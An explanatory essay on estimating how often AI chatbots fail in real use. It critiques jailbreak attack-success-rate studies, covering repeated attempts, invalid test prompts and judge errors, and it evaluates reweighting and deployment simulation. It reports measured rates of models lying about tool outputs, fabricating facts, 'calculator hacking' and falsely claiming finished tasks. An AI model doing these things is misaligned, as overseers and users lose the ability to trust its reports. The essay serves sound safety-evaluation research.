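The clearest breach of conceptual coherence is in how researchers count attempts. Huang and colleagues proposed a new method for getting models to comply with harmful requests. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 89% for the new method and 31% for an established one. But they judged one response per request for the established method, while for the new one they generated 392 responses per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and judged that one.

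Chouldechova and colleagues found that this comes close to counting a success if any of the 392 responses succeeds. When the chance of success on each attempt is r, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ᴷ. With r = 1% and K = 392, that is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

A request that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is therefore almost certain to count as a success under one method and a failure under the other. The 58-point gap doesn't show which method works better.

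Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each request at each model setting. Success on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but success on at least one of 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from a practically zero chance of success to a small one, which adds up over many attempts.

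Two models with the same average success rate on one attempt can have very different rates over repeated attempts. In a made-up example, model A always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while model B complies with each of the 100 requests a fifth of the time. Both have a success rate of 20% on one attempt. If each request is tried 49 times, the share that succeeds at least once is still 20% for model A but above 99.9% for model B.

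Resending the same prompt can succeed nearly as often as an elaborate attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high-randomness setting. At least one of the 50 attempts succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods reached 88% on Llama 2 with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that part of the methods' apparent success came from making many attempts.

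An attack success rate (ASR) can legitimately be based on either one attempt or many attempts per prompt. The single-attempt rate applies to someone who asks once, while a persistent attacker can try hundreds of times and, unlike a fixed test, adapt to each refusal. A developer would need to know how many attempts people make to turn either figure into a failure rate in real use, and an ASR doesn't include that information. Forecasters who sample a prompt repeatedly avoid part of this problem by estimating the chance of failure per response instead of recording one success or failure per prompt.

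### "Harmful" prompts that ask for nothing harmful

The same 160 prompts illustrate a failure of measurement validity. Chu and colleagues wrote ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of large AI companies. Even with no attack, the models they tested "failed" on 31% to 52% of the prompts, and on as many as 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocuous. The adult-content category, for instance, included requests for dating-app tips and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers.

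Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts on political activities, as evidence that the models broke an explicit prohibition. But when the ten prompts in this category were later checked against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, complying with only one would clearly have broken it. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several prompts asked whether the model could produce campaign material, without asking it to produce any or naming a campaign. In the example answers from Llama 3, the model refused the one prompt that clearly called for a violation.

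Someone who reads the policy strictly could count all seven borderline prompts as violations, which would make eight of the ten items valid. On the most lenient reading, only one is valid. A success rate for the category therefore depends more on how the policy is read than on the model.

### How judge errors change the rate

Even with well-chosen prompts, the judge makes mistakes of two kinds. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of other responses that it flags wrongly. Real successes make up a share α of all responses, so correctly flagged ones make up TPR·α. The remaining 1 − α contribute FPR·(1 − α) in false alarms. Adding the two gives the rate that the judge will report on average:

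E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

The judge in the first section's example wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 1,000. Suppose that it also catches only 90% of real successes.

| True rate, α | Real successes flagged | False alarms | Expected ASR | Compared with the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.6% | 0.096% | 3.70% | about 8% too low |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.100% | 0.109% | about 11 times as high |

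At a true rate of 4%, missed successes outnumber false alarms, so the model looks slightly safer than it is. At 0.01%, about 92% of flagged responses are false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel out at about 1%.

A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

This correction works well when the true failure rate is 4%, but at 0.01% a small error in the assumed false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the developer believes the false positive rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.021%, about twice the true failure rate. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value, humans would have to check about 100,000 acceptable responses.

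Wan and colleagues measured how real judges err. They ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack, and one of the researchers labeled every response by hand. The human labels put the success rate at 4.6% overall. For four of the evaluators, the reported counts give these error rates:

| Evaluator | Share of real successes flagged (TPR) | Share of other responses flagged (FPR) | Resulting ASR |
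|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation gives an attack success rate (ASR) within about a percentage point of the human figure, although it missed 35 of the 48 real successes. Its 45 false alarms more than offset the misses. An ASR can therefore be close to correct overall even when the classifier counts the wrong responses as successes.

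Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A search for refusal phrases counts any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, while other evaluators check whether the text is unsafe or whether it fulfills the request. Of the 76 papers in the review, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. The human labels also come from one person applying one guideline, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

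At a true rate of 0.01%, even the lowest FPR in the table would give an ASR about 60 times too high. That factor does not apply directly to ordinary traffic, because a judge's error rates, like a model's failure rate, depend on the mix of inputs. Responses to attacks are often borderline, while most everyday replies are far from it. The judge that Williams and colleagues used flagged about two replies per 100,000 for extremism in ChatGPT traffic, so its FPR for that category there was probably no higher than about 0.002%.

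A judge's errors can also differ from model to model, which makes equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge's mistakes on the second are mostly false alarms. Wan and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. Their human labels showed little difference between the two Llama models, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier made the second look safer, at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation made the first look safer, at 3.5% and 7.7%.

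Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If each request is tried 392 times, one flagged response counts as a success, and false alarms are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on about 32% of requests (1 − 0.999³⁹²). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models as judges, found this problem in real comparisons. In one, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

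### When an attack success rate does estimate something

An ASR can still be meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues define α as a probability, and a study can estimate it by stating its goal distribution, drawing requests from that distribution and using an accurate judge. They apply this in an appendix on comparing risk areas, such as adult content and crime. If the requests in each area come from harmful requests that users actually sent, a higher α in one area means that the system complies more often with requests of that kind under typical use. If a researcher made up the two lists, one could be much harder than the other, and the difference in α could reflect that instead.

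The view that red-team results show only that failures exist is right about exercises in which testers go wherever they find weaknesses, and about suites whose creators can't say what population the prompts represent. But a red-team result can also show how often failures occur across a stated population of attack goals if the goals tested were drawn from it by a known rule. Few published attack success rates meet that condition.

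Even an ideal ASR covers only part of the deployment failure rate. Let h be the share of real use that consists of harmful requests, and β the failure rate on everything else. Then, with one attempt per request:

deployment failure rate = h·α + (1 − h)·β.

If we treat the sensitive requests in the first section's worked example as the harmful ones, a perfect red-team study would report an ASR of 5%. Those requests cause only a third of the failures in use. Everyday requests cause the rest, and a red team has no reason to send them. A developer would have to get h from usage records and β from tests on ordinary requests.

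## The view that suite results can be reweighted by how often each kind of use occurs

A developer can divide use into kinds (in the simplest case, harmful requests and everything else), measure the failure rate on each, and average the rates, weighted by how often each kind occurs. On this view, the developer can correct for a suite's unusual mix of prompts afterwards. The arithmetic is sound, but the method needs a good measurement of the failure rate in ordinary use, where safety suites have the fewest items.

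### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. John Musa, an early figure in software reliability engineering, published an article on operational profiles in 1993. In later slides, Musa (1999) defines an operational profile as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In his example of a telephone service, answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. Because these three operations account for half of all use, a tester who wants to know how often customers meet a failure would give them half of the tests.

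Unlike a telephone service, which has a fixed list of operations, a chatbot accepts any text, so its developer has to decide what counts as a kind of use. The developer might group conversations by topic, for instance, or by what the user wants done. Statisticians call each group a stratum.

### Testing by category or by random use

Software researchers argued for years over whether to use partition testing or random testing. Partition testing divides all possible inputs into classes and tries some from each, much as AILuminate uses 1,000 prompts for each hazard. Random testing draws inputs without regard to class.

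Duran and Ntafos found partition testing and random testing almost equally valuable, although partition testing uses what the tester knows about the program and their assumptions seemed to favor it. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, strengthened this result and looked for the conditions under which partitions help. They concluded that partition testing is good at exposing failures when the input classes are narrow, target expected faults, and have a good chance of containing inputs that trigger them. For example, a programmer who worries about one tricky data structure can write tests that strain it. Passing such tests adds little confidence in the program's daily performance, because the inputs are not typical of daily use.

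When inputs are partitioned into classes, one test can represent a whole class only if every input in it succeeds or every input fails. Hamlet and Taylor call such a class homogeneous. They show that a tester with perfectly homogeneous classes could prove the program correct, but finding those classes is as hard as writing the proof. In practice, a class mixes successes and failures, so a test can pass even though other inputs in its class would fail.

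Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to think that targeted tests have any further significance once a team has repaired every fault those tests exposed. The same applies to a red-team suite once a developer has trained the model on similar attacks. Hamlet and Taylor also defend targeted tests for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that random testing would never produce one, and this defense applies to safety suites too.

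*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) judges testing methods by how reliable the program would be after the team had repaired whatever the tests found. Earlier comparisons judged them by how likely they were to find at least one failure. The paper compares debug testing, which looks for faults in any way that seems promising, with operational testing, which draws inputs in the proportions expected in use.

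Neither debug testing nor testing on samples of real use always leaves a program with the lower failure rate. Suppose a program has two faults, one causing ten failures per 100,000 uses and the other one. Each test in a debug suite has a 5% chance of triggering the rarer fault and no chance of triggering the common one. With 100 tests, the team almost certainly finds and repairs the rarer fault, and the failure rate falls from 11 per 100,000 to 10. A hundred tests drawn from real use would probably reveal neither fault, leaving an expected rate of about 10.9. With 10,000 tests, the debug suite still leaves a rate of 10, but tests drawn from real use bring the expected rate down to about 4.6.

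A testing method that finds more failures than another can therefore leave the program less reliable than the other would, if the failures it finds hardly ever occur in use. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure. A developer who cares about severity would have to repeat the comparison for each level of harm.

The dispute was mostly about how to choose tests. It did not settle whether a developer who has already tested by category can work out the failure rate in real use by weighting each category's results by how often that kind of use occurs.

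### The two estimates

Let Wₕ be the share of real use that falls in stratum h, and let fₕ be the failure rate across real uses of that kind. Grouping the terms of Σ p(x) f(x) by stratum gives

deployment failure rate = Σ Wₕ fₕ.

This is exact for any division into strata that do not overlap and together include all use. The developer doesn't know fₕ, so they substitute sₕ, the failure rate on the suite's items in that stratum:

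stratified estimate = Σ Wₕ sₕ.

A second route gives each item its own weight. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns the deployment failure rate into an average over the suite:

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x).

The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, an input's probability in use divided by its probability of entering the suite. For n items drawn with probabilities q, let yᵢ be 1 if the model fails item i and 0 otherwise. Then:

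importance-weighted estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ.

The two estimates are the same if each item is weighted by its stratum's share of use divided by that stratum's share of the suite. In the worked example, everyday requests make up 99.9% of use and 20% of the suite, so each everyday item has a weight of about 5. Sensitive requests make up 0.1% of use and 80% of the suite, so each has a weight of 0.00125. One everyday failure therefore counts as much as about 4,000 sensitive ones.

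### What the suite has to contain

Reweighting can't supply information about a kind of use that the suite leaves out. If no item in the suite represents a stratum, sₕ doesn't exist for it and no weight can make up for that. Let c be the suite's coverage, the share of real use that falls in strata the suite contains, and let r be the failure rate within that share. The deployment failure rate then lies between

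c·r and c·r + (1 − c).

If a suite covers 99% of uses and the model fails in 15 of every 100,000 covered uses, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 15 to about 1,015 per 100,000. The upper end would require the model to fail on every uncovered use, which is unlikely, but a 1% failure rate on those uses would still add 10 per 100,000. A developer needs some evidence about the uncovered uses to rule out an increase of that size.

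Within each stratum, the model must also have the same average failure rate on the suite's items as in real use. This condition is weaker than Hamlet and Taylor's homogeneity, because the inputs themselves can differ. Safety suites often violate even this condition, because their authors choose hard examples of each topic.

The figures that Yu and colleagues compiled for Claude 3 Haiku show how much the condition matters. Multiplying the model's failure rate on each of the four topics by that topic's share of WildChat queries and summing gives about 1,060 failures per 100,000 queries, about 900 of them on sexual content. But this treats every WildChat query on sexual content as a harmful request like those in the benchmark. If the model should refuse only a third of those queries, and it handled the rest properly, the figure for sexual content would be about 300.

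A developer can reduce the mismatch between suite items and real requests by dividing a topic such as sexual content into narrower categories, for instance health questions, fiction about adults, and requests for prohibited material. Each category needs its own estimate of usage share and enough items to measure its failure rate. If 1,000 items were split evenly among 200 categories, each would have five, too few to measure any but very high failure rates. Broader categories would contain more items each, but those items could differ more from the real requests in the same category.

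### Reweighting the worked example

Suppose both conditions hold. The suite has 1,000 items, of which 200 are a fair sample of everyday use and 800 are a fair sample of sensitive use. The true failure rates are 0.01% and 5%, so the most likely result is no everyday failures and about 40 sensitive ones. The developer knows the usage shares exactly and calculates

0.999 × 0/200 + 0.001 × 40/800 = 0.00005,

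or 5 failures per 100,000 uses. The true rate is about 15. Reweighting has removed the enormous exaggeration in the raw suite failure rate of 4%, but the result is now too low by a factor of three.

The formula is unbiased, and its estimates would average 15 per 100,000 over many suites built this way, but hardly any suite would give a figure close to that. About 98% of suites would contain no everyday failures and give an estimate near 5. In most of the remaining 2%, the model would fail one everyday item, which would raise the estimate by about 500.

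The single figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Passing all 200 everyday items still leaves an upper confidence limit of 1.5%, as calculated earlier. Even after testing 1,000 items, the developer can't rule out a deployment failure rate of about 1,500 per 100,000 uses, or one in 67.

Statisticians summarize this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

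effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size for this suite is about 200, because the 800 sensitive items have so little weight that they add almost nothing to the precision of the overall estimate. Adding another 10,000 sensitive items would leave it at about 200.

The 800 items measure the contribution of sensitive use well. With 40 failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate in sensitive use runs from about 3.5% to 6.5%, so sensitive requests contribute between 3.5 and 6.5 failures per 100,000 uses. A developer can publish that range with some confidence if the items resemble real sensitive requests, and a regulator concerned only with sensitive failures may need no other figure. But a suite that concentrates on hard cases provides the least information about the most common uses, which get the most weight and, in this example, cause two thirds of the failures.

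Mistakes in the usage shares matter much less in this example than the uncertainty left by testing only 200 everyday items. If sensitive requests made up 0.2% of traffic, twice the assumed share, the true deployment failure rate would be about 20 per 100,000 instead of 15.

A developer who planned the suite for reweighting would divide it differently. For a fixed total number of items, the estimate is most precise when the number in each stratum is proportional to Wₕ√(fₕ(1 − fₕ)). In the worked example, about 98% of the items would then be everyday requests. A thousand items would still be too few, because the standard error would be about 32 per 100,000, roughly twice the true rate of 15 per 100,000.

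### Oversampling suspect traffic

Developers want to learn from failures as well as count them, but a sample made up almost entirely of safe everyday replies contains few. They can do both by sampling conversations from real use with unequal but known probabilities. For example, a reviewer might judge every conversation that an automatic screen flags as suspicious but only one in 1,000 of the others. Each failure among the others then counts 1,000 times as much as a failure among the flagged ones. This is importance weighting again, but the developer sets the selection probabilities in advance instead of trying to reconstruct them for a hand-assembled suite.

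How much this saves depends on how many failures the screen misses. Suppose the screen flags 1% of the traffic in the worked example, where the true failure rate is 15 per 100,000. The table shows how many replies someone would have to judge to get a standard error of 3 per 100,000 if they divided the sample most efficiently.

| How the developer samples | Replies to judge |
|---|---|
| At random from all traffic | about 167,000 |
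| By topic, everyday and sensitive | about 116,000 |
| By a screen whose flagged 1% contains 80% of failures | about 48,000 |
| By a screen whose flagged 1% contains 99% of failures | about 6,600 |

Dividing by topic saves less than a third of the work, because most failures are spread thinly across everyday use. A screen that catches 80% of failures saves more, but the developer must still draw most of the sample from unflagged traffic to count the failures the screen missed. The developer doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so the actual savings would be somewhat smaller.

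In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) tested a method of this kind, DeepEST, on image classifiers. DeepEST starts with a large collection of unlabeled images that represent real use. A person can label only a few of them, so DeepEST chooses images that the classifier probably got wrong. The two main warning signs are the classifier's low confidence in its answer and a large distance between the image and the training images.

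DeepEST picks the first image at random. After that, it follows the warning signs about 80% of the time and picks at random the other 20%. It records the probability q with which it selected each image. If the classifier got the image wrong, the error has a weight of 1/q in the estimate, so errors that the method was likely to find count less. The random picks cap this weight, because every remaining image has at least a fifth of the chance it would have in a purely random draw.

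Guerriero and colleagues tested several versions of DeepEST on five combinations of classifier and dataset, each with 10,000 test images whose correct labels they knew. Each version selected 200 images per run, over 30 runs. The most accurate classifier misread 95 of 10,000 handwritten digits. For that classifier, random sampling found about two errors per run, while DeepEST found about 45 when it used low confidence as the sign of a likely error and about 12 when it combined confidence with distance.

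The version of DeepEST that found the most errors did not give the best estimates. The table compares two versions with simple random sampling, using the averages that Guerriero and colleagues report. Precision is one divided by the mean squared error of the estimated accuracy, so a value above 1 means DeepEST did better than random sampling.

| Classifier and dataset | Confidence only: errors found | Confidence only: precision | Combined: errors found | Combined: precision |
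|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, handwritten digits | 23 times as many | 0.8 | 6 times as many | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 24 times as many | 0.6 | 9 times as many | 16.8 |
| CN12, ten kinds of object | 2.8 times as many | 0.6 | 1.9 times as many | 2.8 |
| VGG16, ten kinds of object | 6.7 times as many | 0.1 | 2.0 times as many | 0.5 |
| VGG16, 100 kinds of object | 2.3 times as many | 0.3 | 1.9 times as many | 0.7 |

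On all five classifiers, the confidence version found more errors than random sampling but estimated accuracy less precisely. This is probably because the classifiers made some errors with high confidence. The method seldom selected those images, and when it did, their large weights changed the estimate sharply. The combined version estimated accuracy better on three of the five classifiers and worse on the two VGG16 ones. Oversampling finds failures reliably, but it improves the estimate only if the warning signs predict the failures well.

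The experiment is encouraging for language models because it shows that one sample can serve both purposes, and because the true answer was available to check against. But its classifiers made errors on 1% to 30% of images, while in the production figures from Williams and colleagues, unsafe replies on any one topic, such as sexual content or hate, made up about 0.1% of ChatGPT replies or less. When failures are that rare, missing a few with large weights would matter more.

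Several groups apply related ideas to language models. OpenAI, for example, has announced a tool called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, which are statistical models that use little compute to give each item a probability, to identify "high-value data for evaluation". OpenAI presents LASER as a way to evaluate safety more efficiently, not as a way to estimate failure rates in use. The data it selects could be used to estimate those rates only if OpenAI also recorded each conversation's chance of selection and corrected for it.

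Williams and colleagues suggest this correction for very rare failures but leave it for future work. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a random sample of a million, so they propose skewing the sample toward conversations where misbehavior is more likely and then correcting for the skew. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, also uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of rare model outputs.

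### Where usage shares come from

Reweighting a finished suite requires an operational profile (how often each kind of use occurs), and the companies that run chatbots have the best data for one. Anthropic's Clio system uses Claude to summarize conversations and group them by subject, so staff can see how common each subject is without reading individual conversations. The Anthropic Economic Index matches Claude conversations to a US government list of work tasks. OpenAI and academic economists classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.

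Usage profiles differ widely between products. In its first report, the Economic Index assigned about 37% of Claude conversations to computing and mathematical work, while the ChatGPT study classified only about 4% of messages as computer programming. The categories are not identical, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap. A developer who weighted one product's suite by the other's profile could overweight or underweight programming by a factor of about nine.

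These studies also divide use into categories that suit economists better than safety teams. A stratum such as "writing" includes business letters, which almost never lead to a safety failure, and sexual fiction, which sometimes does. To reweight suite results, a developer needs strata within which the failure rate is fairly even. The developer might separate conversations by whether the user appears distressed, or by how long the user has pressed the model to change its answer.

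The share of messages on a rare topic is hard to measure even with complete logs. Suppose self-harm comes up in 0.05% of messages, as in the WildChat figures, and a classifier catches every such message but also mislabels one in 1,000 other messages as self-harm. The measured share would be about 0.15%, and using it as a weight would triple the estimated contribution of self-harm failures.

Company studies also leave out some traffic, such as business accounts or users who opted out of data sharing. If the missing users ask for different things, the profile describes only the users who remain. Outside researchers have to rely on published summaries or on public logs such as WildChat. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to older models.

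An old public log can still be a fair substitute for recent private data. Williams and colleagues had new models write the next reply in conversations from recent ChatGPT traffic and from WildChat, an older public log. They then compared the failure rates with those measured in production after release. The estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent traffic and 2.44 with WildChat. Since the models and judges were the same, the difference roughly measures the error added by using the wrong population of users.

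In a separate post, OpenAI says failure rates measured on WildChat are surprisingly predictive of production rates, across kinds of failure whose frequencies span four orders of magnitude. Common failures are easy to tell from rare ones over such a wide range, so the average error, a factor of 2.44, is a better guide to how far off a single estimate may be. By the rule of three, a failure rarer than about 0.003% could easily go unseen in the 100,000 conversations OpenAI used.

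Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between that model and the next. They caution that OpenAI changed the models' instructions and made other adjustments during those weeks, so changes in user requests may explain only part of the variation. Even so, a developer who reweights a suite by last year's usage is estimating last year's failure rate, unless they have reason to think usage has stayed the same.

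### Tests against real outcomes

MixEval, released by Ni and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known attempt to fit a benchmark to real use. They collected questions that people had asked on the web and matched each one to the most similar question in existing benchmarks, so the mix of benchmark items followed the mix of web questions. This has much the same effect as reweighting. Model rankings on MixEval correlated at 0.96 with those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

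MixEval is good evidence that a benchmark's mix of questions matters and that matching the mix to real use can help. But it tests knowledge and reasoning, not safety, and its designers checked how it ranks models rather than whether it gives accurate failure rates. A ranking can be correct even if every failure rate is a hundred times too high. Web questions also differ from chatbot conversations, which may run to many turns and include long documents.

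No published safety suite appears to have passed a test in which a developer weights the suite's results by usage shares, predicts a failure rate, and compares it with the rate measured after release. The closest is a comparison by Williams and colleagues, who used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts to predict production failure rates for GPT-5.4. Instead of applying usage shares, they assumed that suite and production failure rates would be related as they had been for three earlier models.

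The data allow a simple check on reweighting. If a topic's share of use and the relative difficulty of its suite items both stayed constant, the production failure rate would be a fixed multiple of the suite failure rate. That multiple would reflect both the usage share and the extra difficulty of the suite's items, so even a suite of unusually hard prompts could pass the check. The table gives the multiple for four of the nine topics, in production failures per 100,000 replies for each percentage point of suite failure.

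| Topic | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Sexual content | 12.9 | 8.0 | 22.7 | 16.4 |
| Hate | 1.0 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The multiple was nearly constant for violence, the steadiest topic. Applying GPT-5's multiple to GPT-5.4 would have predicted about 14 violent replies per 100,000, and Williams and colleagues measured 13.7. For hate, the same method would have predicted about 6 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 39.0. Sampling noise explains some of the variation, since a suite failure rate of 2% may be based on only a few items. Users may also have changed what they asked for, but the share of requests that were hateful would have had to rise about sevenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 to explain the whole error, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, retraining changed the model's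 failure rates on the suite's hard prompts and on users' ordinary prompts by different proportions.

Two topics have no usable multiple. None of the four models gave an extremist reply in the suite, but each gave some in production. On non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, GPT-5.4 passed every item in the suite but produced 11.4 unsafe replies per 100,000 in production. Any weight multiplied by a suite failure rate of zero gives zero, as it did for everyday use in the worked example.

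Williams and colleagues used a more flexible method than a fixed multiple. For each topic, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the suite and production failure rates, which lets production failures rise faster or slower than suite failures. Each line is based on only three earlier models, so it can easily be wrong. For sexual content, the earlier model with the lowest production rate had the highest suite failure rate, so the fitted line slopes downward. GPT-5.4's suite failure rate rose to 6.7%, for which the line gives a production rate of about 54 per 100,000, judging from the published figures, but the measured rate was 110.2.

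## The view that suites should give way to samples of real traffic for estimating rates

Williams and colleagues came closer when they forecast GPT-5.4's rate for sexual content without a suite. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in each, and counted the unsafe replies. This gave a forecast of 92.1 per 100,000, and they measured 110.2 in production.

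This method is called deployment simulation. If a developer draws inputs at random from recent use, the mix of test inputs, q, is already close to the mix in use, p, so the developer doesn't have to define strata or estimate usage shares. The developer still needs a large enough sample of conversations and a judge that can recognize the failures in them.

The proposal applies only to estimating rates. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional suites crucial for stress tests and for rare, severe failures. OpenAI likewise describes simulation as a complement to red teaming in its announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

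### Replaying recent conversations

To forecast how a new model X will behave from conversations with an older model Y, a developer goes through five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
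3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
4. Fix a judge for each kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judges on real conversations with X and compare.

The last step sets the method apart from an ordinary suite. Unlike a pass rate of 96%, a forecast of 92.1 per 100,000 is a prediction about use that could turn out to be wrong.

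Each prefix contains Y's earlier replies, so X continues a conversation it didn't start. If X would have refused the user's first request, a real conversation with X might never have reached the sampled message. Williams and colleagues simulate only one reply because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

Three members of the team published an earlier version, which they called production evaluations, on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. The 2026 paper refines their list of misaligned behaviors and tests the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other 9 are kinds of deception,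 such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers left out OpenAI employees and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as the business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and file attachments mentioned earlier. Their main results therefore may not hold for a company's customer-service bot, or for someone asking ChatGPT about an uploaded contract.

### How close the forecasts came

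The researchers forecast rates for 20 categories in each of three models, which gave 60 pairs of predicted and measured rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is high, but the measured rates for GPT-5.4 run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, and across a range that wide, a method that could only tell rare failures from common ones would also produce a high correlation.

The typical size of the error is more useful to a developer. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, so about half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate, but says the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

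| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

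The simulation succeeded most clearly on lying about tools, where the model misstates a tool's output or invents one. The rate of this behavior more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the method predicted the direction of change. When a production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. In the disallowed-content categories where OpenAI also had Challenging Prompts results, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the suites. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% among its key points but omits the restriction to these larger changes.

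The 92% comes from 12 correct predictions out of 13. Even if we treat these as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. A developer also can't know before release which rates will move by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 disallowed-content comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times, or 74%. Some of the misses hardly matter. The self-harm rate, for instance, went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and no method could reliably predict the direction of so small a change.

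### Against a forecast of no change

A developer can forecast a new model's failure rates without testing it by assuming that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues predicted that simulation would give more accurate forecasts than this assumption for GPT-5.4, but their test did not support the prediction (p = 0.66).

The test scores each forecast by how surprising it makes the measured result. If g is the forecast and θ the measured rate, the loss is

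−[θ ln g + (1 − θ) ln(1 − g)],

which is lowest when g equals θ. The researchers subtracted the loss of the no-change forecast from the loss of the simulation in each category and averaged the 20 differences. If neither method were better, each difference would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. They therefore recalculated the average for all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of signs. In 66% of them, the average favored simulation at least as strongly as the real one did.

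Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but a few common behaviors determined the average. Simulation's poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its large gain on lying about tools. If the fabricated facts category alone were removed, simulation would have the lower average loss, so the test is weak evidence in either direction.

This scoring rule also gives common behaviors far more weight than rare ones. The forecast was 3.5 times too low for extremism and 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts, yet the second error counted about 40 times as much. Williams and colleagues say they care most about large multiplicative errors, but they chose this rule because it suits statistical testing. Simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but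 in only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

A forecast of no change is hard to outperform when most rates stay about the same, but it can never predict an increase. It therefore can't help a developer find out whether a new model has introduced a problem.

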